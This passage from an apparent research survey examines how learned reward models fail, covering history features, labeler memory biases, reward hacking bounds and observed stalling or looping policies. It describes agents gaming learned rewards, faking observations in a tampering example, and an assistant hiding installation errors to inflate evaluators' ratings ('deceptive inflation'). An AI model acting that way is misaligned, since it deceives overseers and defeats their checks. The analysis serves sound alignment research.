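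One experiment did let the policy explore. Kim and colleagues taught Hopper to do a double backflip, which requires the reward model to track how many times the robot has turned. They collected 100 human comparisons in each of three rounds while the policy trained. The agent learned the double backflip with the transformer reward but not with a step-by-step reward.

Most of these policies had no access to history, even though their rewards depended on it. When Kim and colleagues gave the policy the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input, the transformer's average fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 in the locomotion tasks. They suspect that the learning algorithm's settings suited only policies without history. Early and colleagues had found instead that agents needed the memory state, but in their tasks the right action depended on something the current state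 did not show.

### The same labels in other hands

Two later studies trained new reward models on the human labels that Kim and colleagues collected. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) tuned the step-by-step network more carefully and trained it on random sections of each clip. A model with history cannot use this form of data augmentation, because cutting off the beginning of a clip removes information that the later scores depend on.

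In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) rebuilt both the step-by-step network and the transformer. For the locomotion tasks, they prevented both models from giving negative rewards, because a policy that expects negative rewards may learn to end the episode early by falling over. In the table, "replay" means runs recorded while an agent was learning, and "expert mix" means equal amounts of expert and mediocre behaviour.

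| Reward model | Hopper, replay | Hopper, expert mix | Walker2d, replay | Walker2d, expert mix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step, Kim and colleagues | 11.6 | 57.8 | 72.1 | 108.3 | 62.4 |
| Step-by-step, *Inverse Preference Learning* | 70.2 | 103.0 | 68.8 | 109.1 | 87.8 |
| Step-by-step, Gao and colleagues | 64.3 | 86.3 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 77.7 |
| Transformer, Kim and colleagues | 84.5 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 110.1 | 83.7 |
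| Transformer, Gao and colleagues | 77.4 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 102.2 | 80.6 |

On the Hopper replay data, the step-by-step model's score ranged from 11.6 to 70.2 depending on who built it. The average for step-by-step models varied by 25 points between studies, more than the transformer's original lead of 21. When Gao and colleagues built both models, the transformer led by only three points on average and won on two of the four datasets. Their results also varied between runs, with standard deviations above 20 points for both models on the Hopper expert mix.

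With the robot arm, the retuned step-by-step network in *Inverse Preference Learning* beat the original transformer on all four datasets, averaging 79.7 against 74.7. Gao and colleagues also used human labels for a task where a robot hand has to turn a pen. On demonstrations by people, both architectures failed, scoring 14.1 (step-by-step) and 11.2 (transformer), compared with 78.5 for the true reward.

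Neither study retested AntMaze, where the transformer had its largest lead. History might well help there, since Kim and colleagues note that people judged the robot partly by the direction it was heading. But a better-tuned step-by-step network might also close much of the gap, as it did elsewhere.

### When the position count starts again

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a transformer reward model did worse on three locomotion tasks than a network that scores each step separately, and that performance fluctuated more during training with the transformer. Their labels came from crowd workers through *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform and collection of datasets for learning from human feedback.

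They suggest that the cause is how a transformer represents order. The network adds a position code, a list of numbers learned during training, to the input for each step. The labelled clips had 200 steps, so the model learned codes only for positions 1 to 200, but the runs it later had to score could last 1,000 steps.

One way around this is to cut a long run into 200-step pieces and score each separately, but then the position count restarts every 200 steps. Tu and colleagues plotted the rewards for a 712-step Hopper run that ended in a fall. For the first 600 steps, the transformer's reward rose and fell in a 200-step cycle and responded only weakly to jumps and landings. The step-by-step reward followed the jumps, the landings and the final fall.

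The cancellation of step counts described earlier may explain this pattern. Both clips in a comparison contained positions 1 to 200, so a score that depended only on position would have largely cancelled out during training, and the labels would have done little to keep it flat. When someone joins several pieces into one run, this arbitrary pattern becomes part of the reward.

Splitting a run into segments also erases the model's memory at every boundary. If an agent collected a key at step 190, the model would have no record of it at step 201.

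Kim and colleagues instead scored each step of a long run by giving the transformer the most recent steps, up to the length of a training clip, and using only the score for the last one. After the opening stretch of a run, the current step is always in the last position, so the model never receives an unfamiliar position code and the score has no built-in cycle. The model still loses information from before the window, but gradually instead of all at once.

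The different scoring methods might therefore explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. The studies also differed in who gave the labels, how many labels there were and how long the clips lasted. The position codes remain a plausible explanation, but nobody has separated their effect from the effects of these other differences.

### Testing under distribution shift

Almost all of the transformer results come from offline reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence of whether history helps to fit human labels than of what happens when a policy starts exploiting the reward.

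Gao and colleagues came closer to testing this by using preferences from one dataset and training the policy on another. Their method adds information about the future instead of the past. They illustrate it with a choice between a risky action, which leads to a good outcome 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, and a safe action, which always leads to a neutral outcome. In a small set of labelled comparisons, however, the risky action happens to lead to the good outcome in three of its five appearances.

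A step-by-step reward model can fit the labels by assigning reward to the good outcome, the risky action, or both. It predicted the labels perfectly in all 500 trials, but in almost half of them it scored the risky action above the safe one. Gao and colleagues instead fitted a score for each action given what happened next, then averaged that score over the likely outcomes, as estimated from a larger unlabelled dataset. This method consistently scored the safe action higher. It also outperformed both the step-by-step network and the transformer in most of the robot tasks with mismatched datasets.

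Information about other steps can therefore reduce confusion when separate data show how often each outcome occurs. But this result may not carry over to step counts and event flags, because they describe past steps, which mostly indicate who was acting, whereas future steps show how an action turned out.

None of these experiments keeps the comparisons fixed, changes only how much history the reward model receives, and then lets a policy move away from the training data. Confusing Minigrid could support such a test with little extra work. The researchers could delete the ripple from the recorded observations, train a second reward model on the same comparisons, and see whether policies trained with it fail less often. They report that a standard training run on the simplest version of the tasks takes about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

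## Does withholding history avoid the problem?

Withholding history avoids the problem only if the labels don't depend on the past. A reward model without history features cannot misuse a step count or an event flag. But if an earlier event influenced people's choices, it becomes a hidden cause, and the model attributes its influence to whatever visible features tend to accompany it.

Suppose people compare two runs of a kitchen robot, and 88% of the time they choose the run in which it switched off the hob before wiping it. The reward model's input omits this event but includes the arm's final position. Exactly one run in each pair ends with the arm on the left, next to the switch, and in 90% of pairs it is the run with the hob off. The run that ends on the left therefore wins with a probability of 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 80%. This makes the best-fitting weight on "arm on the left"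 ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4, although the true weight is zero.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. More comparisons of the same kind only make the estimate of 1.4 more precise. If the event were an input, the same data would move its weight towards 2 and the arm's weight towards zero. Without that input, a policy can earn the 1.4 points by parking the arm on the left and leaving the hob on.

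### Feeding without seeing the food

Tien and colleagues tested the effect of a hidden cause in the Feeding task. The labels still depended on where the food ended up, but the reward model no longer received that information.

| Reward used to train the policy | Success rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with all causes as inputs | 0.973 | 126.1 |
| Learned, without the food | 0.040 | −120.8 |
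| True reward, policy without the food | 0.990 | 128.9 |

With the food hidden, the robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. The reward model had put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, which matters, and also on one joint angle and two components of the action, which should not have earned reward.

The last row of the table shows that the policy didn't need to observe the food. A robot can learn to keep the spoon level without checking its contents, as long as its reward falls whenever food spills. The reward model doesn't receive that signal and has to infer from the labels what made one run better than another. In some tasks, such as Key, the agent needs the hidden information too.

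When the food was hidden, the estimated KL divergence between the reward model's training data and the policy's behaviour rose from 4.7 to 45.7. The EPIC distance from the true reward on the training data rose from 0.165 to 0.684, which corresponds to a fall in correlation from 0.95 to 0.06. The worse reward was therefore plainly worse even on the training data, whereas in the experiments with noisy labels and larger networks it had looked slightly better on that data. However, a developer without the true reward could not calculate this distance.

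The success rate of 0.973 is much higher than the 0.603 in the main experiment. The likely reason is a larger network, since the divergence of 4.7 matches the one reported for a model with three layers of 256 units.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about history, because the food counts describe the current state. But the causal structure is the same, and food on the floor is a trace of an earlier spill. The size of the effect would probably differ, since if an earlier event mattered less to the labels than the food did, the reward model would have less influence to wrongly attribute to other features.

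### The form in which history arrives

In Itch Scratching, the reward model failed even though its inputs included the tool's previous position and force. More data, a larger network, error-free labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs did not solve the problem. The ready-made "scratched" flag, which records whether the robot has just made a valid scratching motion, did help. It also reduced the estimated divergence from 15.6 to 8.6.

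The raw numbers are hard to use, as a simple case shows. Suppose a scratch requires the tool to move at least 1 cm in either direction along the arm. Let d be the current position minus the previous one. Movements of +2 cm and −2 cm should both earn more than no movement, but a linear score w × d gives them 2w and −2w, which cannot both exceed the 0 it gives for no movement. A neural network can represent the correct rule, but it also has to combine that rule with a limit on force and a test for contact with the itch. Closeness to the itch is much easier to learn and predicts the labels fairly well throughout a run.

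The gradient maps fit this explanation. Each input's effect on the score stayed roughly constant over time, but under the correct rule the previous position should matter only when the tool is touching the itch.

Some of the failure might also come from information missing from the inputs. Tien and colleagues say the scratching reward depends on the last point of contact. If the tool lifts off the skin for several steps, its position one step ago is not its last point of contact. But their formula for the reward uses only the previous step, which would make the inputs sufficient.

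More history might therefore have helped less than the same history in a better form. One yes-or-no flag worked far better than four numbers about the previous step, even though those numbers contained most or all of what the model needed. However, this flag was almost a part of the true reward. A designer who can compute it already knows which event matters and how to detect it, and could reward that event directly. The result is much weaker evidence about flags that designers add on a guess, such as the one for passing a doorway, which may themselves be false cues.

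### When memory sways the labeler

The past can also influence a label without affecting how good the behaviour was. The peak-end rule is the best-known example. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, an ethical analysis, describes one of the founding experiments. People held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When they later had to repeat one of the trials, most chose the longer one.

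Suppose the pain is 8 points per second at 14°C and falls steadily to 6 during the extra half minute. The short trial adds up to 480 points and the long one to 690. But the average of the peak and the end is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so a person who judges by that average prefers the long trial even though it involves more total pain.

In a meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found that the peak-end effect was large and robust, and stronger than the effect of an experience's duration or beginning. *PREFAB* (2026), a study of how people label their own emotions, cites evidence that the peak-end effect strongly influences labels given afterwards.

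It is less clear how much the rule affects people who watch short clips of robots. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews its limits. The classic demonstrations involved intense experiences such as pain. When people rated whole days, the duration-weighted average of their feelings predicted the ratings best, and the ends hardly mattered. Watching a clip of a robot arm is not an intense experience, but the effect is strongest soon after the event, and labelers usually answer right away.

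Recency bias may be more relevant to clips. Vestergaard and Schultz (2015), in *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, showed people sequences of virtual coins and found that they systematically preferred sequences that grew to more valuable ones that declined. The researchers' explanation is a leaky running total, in which earlier values fade:

V = Σ λ^(T−t) · r_t

where T is the last step and λ is a number below 1. With λ = 0.8, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a remembered value of about 11.6, while 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 has one of about 9.5, even though the declining sequence is worth 17 and the growing one only 15. The myopic user that Tien and colleagues simulated follows the same formula with λ = 0.99.

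*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) tries to reduce such effects by playing two short clips side by side. This stops either clip from being fresher in memory but only partly addresses the peak-end effect, since each clip still has its own peak and end.

A preference for good endings is not always a mistake, however. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how much it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, this is

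regret = V*(start) − (Σ r + V*(end))

where V* is the total reward that the best policy could still earn from a state. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal eight steps away. In one four-step clip it moves four steps closer, and in another it moves four steps further away. Both clips have a summed reward of −4, but the regret is 0 in the first and 8 in the second. A labeler who looks mainly at where each clip ends will choose correctly.

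### Which judgment should the policy serve?

Withholding history from the reward model leaves a memory bias in the labels, where it acts like any other hidden cause. If labelers overvalue endings and the model cannot tell where a clip ends, it may assign extra reward to whatever is usually visible at the end, such as an arm at rest.

Early and colleagues argue that a reward model should therefore include the bias, whatever the policy is supposed to do with it. Suppose a run's true value is the sum of its rewards, but people's judgment adds two extra helpings of the final step:

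judgment = Σ r_t + 2 · r_last

A steady policy that earns 1 point on each of ten steps has a true value of 10 and a judgment of 12. A policy that earns 0.7 on nine steps and 3 on the last has a true value of 9.3 and a judgment of 15.3. If a model's input identifies the last step, the model can represent both the true value and the extra weight that the judgment puts on that step. Its developers can train on the full judgment, which favours the second policy, or remove the extra weight, which favours the steady one.

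Early and colleagues leave this choice open. They relate it to the difference between what people want and what they would want to want, and to the difference between utility as people experience it and as they remember it. As an example of serving the bias, they describe a holiday planner that learns from star ratings and spends more of the budget on key moments, because those will shape how customers remember the trip.

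Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) in effect favor the remembered judgment in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*. In their model, a person has an internal state u, such as amusement or frustration, that changes during an interaction. The policy's objective is the expected sum of r(s, u, a), the person's satisfaction given that state. If an earlier joke makes a later paragraph more enjoyable, the objective includes all of the extra enjoyment.

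The algorithm never observes u, but Kausik and colleagues prove that it can replace u with its probability distribution given the visible history without changing the value of any policy. This is another reason to keep history, but treating every possible history as a separate state takes a lot of computation, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. An environment with 20 combinations of state and action has 20¹⁰ histories of ten steps, or about ten trillion. Kausik and colleagues' algorithms avoid this growth by using the structure of the problem. The theory assumes that the person's internal state affects the reward but not what happens next in the environment.

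The case for serving the remembered judgment is strongest when the rater also had the experience. A pleasant memory of a holiday, for example, is part of what the customer paid for. Even then, the remembered judgment can conflict with the experience itself, as when a doctor prolongs an unpleasant procedure so that it ends more gently. The case is weak when a hired annotator watches a robot serve someone else. That person gains nothing from a memorable last second in the annotator's clip, so the bias is a measurement error.

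Correcting the error requires information that the labels don't contain. The formula above fits equally well whether people overrate endings or good endings really are worth three times as much. Vestergaard and Schultz could call their subjects' choices suboptimal because each coin had a known value. A developer could also measure labelers' biases on tasks with a known true reward, but would have to assume that the same biases apply to the real task.

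In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) builds assumptions about timing into the preference data. The study uses 876 corrections by 120 people who interrupted a robot. One version assumes the value of the robot's behaviour falls at every step until the person intervenes. Another, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumes the value rises to a peak and then falls, and an algorithm estimates where the peak was.

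Preferences built from the period before the intervention were good for predicting corrections, while comparisons between the corrected motion and the robot's original plan were especially good for inferring the person's goal. This fits the idea that timing is better evidence of a person's reaction than of their goal. The assumptions used to build preferences can also create a false cue. As with the T-REX clips, a model could use the step count alone to satisfy every pair that ranks an earlier step above a later one.

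### Evaluators who miss part of the run

In the cases so far, the labeler knew about the earlier event but the reward model had no information about it. The reverse can also happen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people see only part of what an agent did. In one example, an assistant can try to install a software package, and an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean either that it hid a failure or that it never tried.

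The evaluator forms a belief B about what happened and judges the run by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF, which assumes that the evaluator saw everything, then learns

G_obs(run) = Σ B(run′ | what the evaluator saw) · G(run′)

where G is the true value and the sum covers every run that the evaluator thinks possible. The following invented values show what goes wrong if the evaluator considers both explanations of a silent log equally likely.

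| Outcome | Log | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | Success message | 5 | 5 |
| Installation fails, error shown | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | Silent | −6 | −3 |
| No attempt | Silent | 0 | −3 |

If half of all attempts fail, an honest attempt has an average value of 0 and appears to have that value. An attempt with errors suppressed appears to be worth 1 but is really worth −0.5, so the policy learns to suppress errors. It stops only if the evaluator believes there is more than a 5 in 6 chance that a silent log hides a failure. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example and found that the policy switched exactly where the theory predicted.

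Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy makes evaluators overestimate it more than they overestimate the truly best policy, so it appears more valuable. Evaluators who are too suspicious cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the policy gives up true value to keep them from underestimating it. For example, it may fill the log with detail that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the learned policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons.

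Giving the reward model more history does not help here. In this analysis, the learned value can already depend on the complete run, including the command that suppressed the errors. A model with that information would learn that suppressing errors leads to better ratings, because in the labels it does. Either the evaluator has to see the missing history, or the learning algorithm has to account for what the evaluator did not know.

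Lang and colleagues tried the second approach by giving the algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three of four simulated cases in which standard RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. Different true values can still produce identical judgments. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that it did. Adding 9 points to successes with suppression and subtracting 1 point from those without leaves the expected value unchanged (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0), so no number of comparisons can reveal whether suppression is acceptable.

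In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's exact beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values, provided there is no such ambiguity. They suggest modelling what people believe about the features that matter to them instead of about the entire environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach.

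### Can history expose a faked observation?

An agent might also interfere with the information that the reward function receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a grid world where an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of that area. By visiting a certain cell, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view. The agent gets the most reward by filling the view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

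A reward that depends only on the latest view cannot distinguish faked success from real success if the two look the same, but a reward that depends on every observation and action so far can, because its input includes the actions that led to the fake. In the grid world, the agent could receive reward only if it takes one step up, then moves right, then stops. An agent that makes a detour to collect fake diamonds would then receive none.

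Everitt and colleagues prove that a history-based reward function of this kind always exists if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. Because the policy never chooses at random, the reward function can check at every step whether the agent has followed it. They call the solution "perhaps impractical", since anyone who could write down the policy could install it directly. A useful reward function would have to reward success achieved in ways the designer had not foreseen.

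The proof also concerns what a designer could write rather than what a model would learn from comparisons. To learn that a detour to the fake diamonds makes the final view worthless, a reward model needs examples of the detour and labelers who noticed it. If the labelers saw only the final view, they would prefer the runs with fakes, and a model given the full history could learn to reward the detour.

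Memory can even make faking more rewarding. In the Key task, an agent that caused the model to register a key the agent did not have would benefit for the rest of the episode, because the flag never switches back. With a reward based only on the current observation, the benefit would end as soon as the fake disappeared from view.

Everitt and colleagues also consider rewards based on the agent's belief state, the summary of the past that it uses to predict future observations. An agent that knows it has taped a picture to its lens should not believe that there are more diamonds in the goal area, so the picture should not raise its reward. The belief state is shorter than the full history and contains everything the agent uses to plan. This solution assumes that the observations reveal enough about progress on the task and that the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.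 If the function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can still earn reward by entering them.

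## How do policies misbehave when trained against a confused reward model?

Policies learn whatever raises the reward model's score, which may mean stalling, repeating an action or ending an episode early instead of doing the task. Researchers have seen several such behaviours in video games and simulated robots. The same mechanism should produce others, but apparently no one has documented these in a trained policy.

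### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose an agent can reach a goal in 100 steps. Reaching it earns 10 points and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 600 steps. The learned reward is correct except that it adds 0.1 points to every step, an error 1% as large as the reward for the goal.

| Behaviour | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 10 | 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 |
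| Never reaches the goal | 0 | 0.1 × 600 = 60 |
| Waits, then reaches the goal on the last step | 10 | 10 + 0.1 × 600 = 70 |

The 500 extra steps are worth 50 points, which outweighs the goal's 10. An agent that can time its arrival will wait until the last step, and one that can't will score higher by staying away than by going straight to the goal. Because the bonus is constant, it cancels in comparisons between segments of equal length, so those comparisons would never reveal the error.

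The damage also depends on the discount factor γ, by which many algorithms multiply a reward for each step of delay. A bonus of 0.1 per step that never ends is worth 0.1/(1 − γ), or 10 points when γ is 0.99 and 100 points when it is 0.999. The agent gains nothing by waiting at the first setting but gains a lot at the second, so the same reward model can look harmless in one training run and fail in another.

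A false cue usually causes harm more gradually. At first the cue and good behaviour occur together. But reinforcement learning strengthens any change in the policy's behaviour that raises the score, including changes that increase the cue without improving the task, which are often easier to find. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow on a motorway. Among ordinary drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. A policy trained to raise the average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind the blockage stood still. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the data that made speed look like a good measure contained almost no such cases.

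Outside the training data, the reward model can err in either direction, but policy optimisation favours states that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good and their learned returns have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one point. The policy with the highest learned return will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. With only ten policies, it will be overrated by about 1.5 points.

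### What low error guarantees

A policy trained on a reward model with low average error on the training data can still have high regret, which is the best policy's true return minus the trained policy's true return. Suppose the learned reward is exact except in states that make up one in 10,000 training steps, where it is 10 points too high. Its average error is 0.001, but a policy that finds a way to stay in those states receives 10 points too many at every step.

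Regret can be bounded if the data cover every combination of state and action. Suppose each combination makes up at least a fraction p of the data and the average absolute error of the learned reward is ε. Then no single error can exceed ε/p. The learned reward can underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one, each by at most ε/p per step, so the regret per step is at most 2ε/p. With ε = 0.001 and p = 0.01, this is 0.2 points. But with a million combinations, p is at most one in a million, and the bound is at least 2,000 points. History features multiply the number of combinations, which makes such a guarantee much harder to obtain.

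Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require full coverage. They start from a base policy, such as the one that produced the training data, and assume that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ on its behaviour. If one measures both gains over the base policy in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

where χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. The reasoning is that the learned reward consists of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it on the old data. Optimisation can increase either part. The square root limits how much of the learned gain could have come from the remainder.

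If the new policy spends all its time in situations that make up a fraction q of the base policy's experience, and visits them in the same proportions as the base policy does, χ² equals 1/q − 1. With ρ = 0.9, a learned gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4 when q is one half, but when q is 1%, even a learned gain of 3 is compatible with a true loss of 1.5. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy visits situations that the base policy never visits.

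Keeping the policy's actions close to the base policy's does not provide the same protection, because small changes add up over an episode. An agent with a 5% chance of finishing at each step takes 20 steps on average. Lowering that chance to 1% barely changes its behaviour at any one step but makes its episodes five times as long on average. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on differences in actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They also compared penalties in four tasks with hand-written proxy rewards. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, on a different scale for each task.

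| Task | Base policy | Proxy reward, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, training reduced the true reward in every task. In insulin dosing, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of the drug. A policy could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

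A guarantee against reward hacking that covers every possible policy is nearly unattainable. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if changing the policy can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. They prove that, when policies may choose actions at random, two rewards avoid this only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them treats all policies as equal. The return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small shift in those frequencies will raise one return and lower the other.

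With a finite set of policies, an imperfect reward can be safe. For example, if a robot should clean three equally important rooms but its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises the reward makes the house dirtier overall. But if the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms. The theorem about random policies shows only that a harmful change exists. It applies to almost every learned reward, including those that train excellent policies, so it doesn't establish how often training will find such a change.

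Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that training may take a long time to find an option that the reward model overrates. In the common softmax design, each option's influence on the update is proportional to its current probability, so an option that the policy almost never chooses has little effect at first. They prove that training on the learned reward produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward up to time T if the options with wrong scores start with a low enough total probability. The maximum allowed probability shrinks exponentially with T. For errors of one point, features of size one and a tolerance of 5%, it is about 5 in a million at T = 1 and 2 in 10 billion at T = 2.

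Shang and colleagues prove their result for single choices with exact updates, not for episodes with many steps, but the same reasoning suggests that a policy will probably first exploit the errors it already triggers by chance. Most policies already produce episodes of slightly different lengths, so if the reward model favors length, training can reinforce the longer ones from the start. A trick that needs a long and exact sequence of actions may never occur at all. Shang and colleagues also find that some errors help, such as a low score for a mediocre option that would otherwise have slowed training.

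### Prolonging or ending an episode

The table classifies misbehaviour by the cue that the learned reward relies on.

| Behaviour | What raises the learned score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonging an episode | Each additional step | Observed in trained policies |
| Ending an episode early | Avoiding steps with negative scores | Observed in imitation learning |
| Repeating an event | Each occurrence, or each approach to it | Observed in trained policies |
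| Waiting for a step count | Being in the right place after a certain time | Predicted |
| Setting a memory flag without doing the task | Each step after the flag switches on | Predicted |

The drawer failures reported in 2026 by Luo and colleagues and by Bakshi and Bose are not on the list, because neither study traced them to a history cue.

The researchers wrote the do-nothing policies for Beam Rider and Breakout by hand as probes, so these policies show what the learned reward would favour but not what training would produce. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* also describes a policy that did learn to stall. Trained in Beam Rider on an earlier version of the learned reward, it repeatedly moved left and right, which kept its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes. It survived for a very long time but scored an average of 2.2 points in its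 first 2,000 steps, compared with 2,135 for a policy trained on the true score.

The researchers' final reward model gave those 2,000 steps a total of 28.8, against 36.7 for the same number of steps by the good player. But comparing equal lengths removes the stalling policy's main advantage, which is that it survives longer. At these rates, its total would exceed the good player's if it survived only 28% longer.

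Length had a similar effect in Space Invaders. One of the researchers recorded two games, one spent hiding behind a barrier without shooting and one spent shooting only two columns of aliens. The hiding game scored nothing but lasted 938 steps and had a predicted return of 83.0. The shooting game scored 315 points in 728 steps and had a predicted return of 56.2. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each, the hiding game had the slightly lower predicted return, 32.4 versus 34.6.

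Results from Seaquest, a submarine game, suggest that the per-step bias can be positive or negative. The researchers fitted rewards to the same 12 demonstrations in three ways: their own Bayesian method, a group of five networks trained by the earlier T-REX method, and a network with dropout, which randomly switches off connections. The T-REX predictions are relative to a weak player's return.

| Reward | Predicted return, best of four players | Predicted return, doing nothing | True score of policies trained on it |
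|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 56 | 2,472 | 606 and 735 |
| T-REX group | −386 | −19,818 | 0 |
| Dropout | 280 | 16,211 | 0 |

Doing nothing kept the game going for 99,994 steps, against about 2,265 for the best player. Under the Bayesian reward both earned about 0.025 points per step, so the difference in their predicted returns came entirely from game length. The T-REX networks learned from clips, while the dropout network learned from whole games. If the clips had equal lengths, as in the original method, they could not determine the constant added to each step's reward. Training on whole games favours a positive constant if better players last longer, which may explain the opposite signs. The two zeros in the last column could reflect opposite failures, with one policy ending its games quickly and the other idling, but the study does not describe how these policies played.

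A policy can also prolong a game to avoid a loss. Christiano and colleagues trained one version of their Pong reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. This happened even though the reward model had no step count, because the early comparisons captured only part of the true reward and long volleys satisfied that part.

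Removing the ends of episodes also creates problems. Christiano and colleagues replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used the same approach in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and their Seaquest agents never learned to surface. The extra time an agent could spend shooting if it stayed underwater outweighed the small penalty for the end of a game. The rule that generated the labels was partly at fault, so even a reward model that copied it perfectly could have encouraged this behaviour.

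### Survival bias in imitation learning

The clearest controlled evidence on how the sign of the per-step reward affects behavior comes from adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert, and the policy earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Because the agent implicitly earns zero after an episode ends, the first reward encourages it to prolong the episode and the second encourages it to end the episode early.

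*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a three-state example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for moving from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for reaching the goal and almost nothing for going back. With γ = 0.99, the loop earns a total of 1.06 and the direct route only 0.77, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as non-expert behaviour. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* shows that the bias can persist even in a more favourable case, where an "oracle" rewards exactly the expert's action in every state.

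Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 at every step. In Hopper, where the episode ends if the robot falls, the resulting constant reward trained a policy to about a third of the expert's performance, better than behavioural cloning. So a high score in such a task is weak evidence that the reward model has learned anything. On two robot-arm tasks where speed matters, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

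They report the opposite failure when the reward can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps and gives most of them negative rewards, so agents commonly end the episode sooner to avoid further penalties.

These rewards came from demonstrations, so the results don't show how often preference learning produces such a bias. But the effect on the policy should be the same, because reinforcement learning uses only the scores.

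### Repeating a rewarded event

Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs on nine Atari games and used them to train new agents from scratch. Each reward model's input was four frames, without actions or a step count. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept receiving labels. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

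Ibarz and colleagues attribute such failures partly to badly timed rewards. Each label covers a 25-step clip and doesn't show which steps mattered. Suppose collecting an item is worth one point, but the reward model gives 0.1 to each of the ten steps leading up to it. An agent can then earn reward indefinitely by repeatedly approaching the item and backing away. Potential-based shaping would not have this effect, since the agent would lose roughly as much reward by backing away as it gained by approaching.

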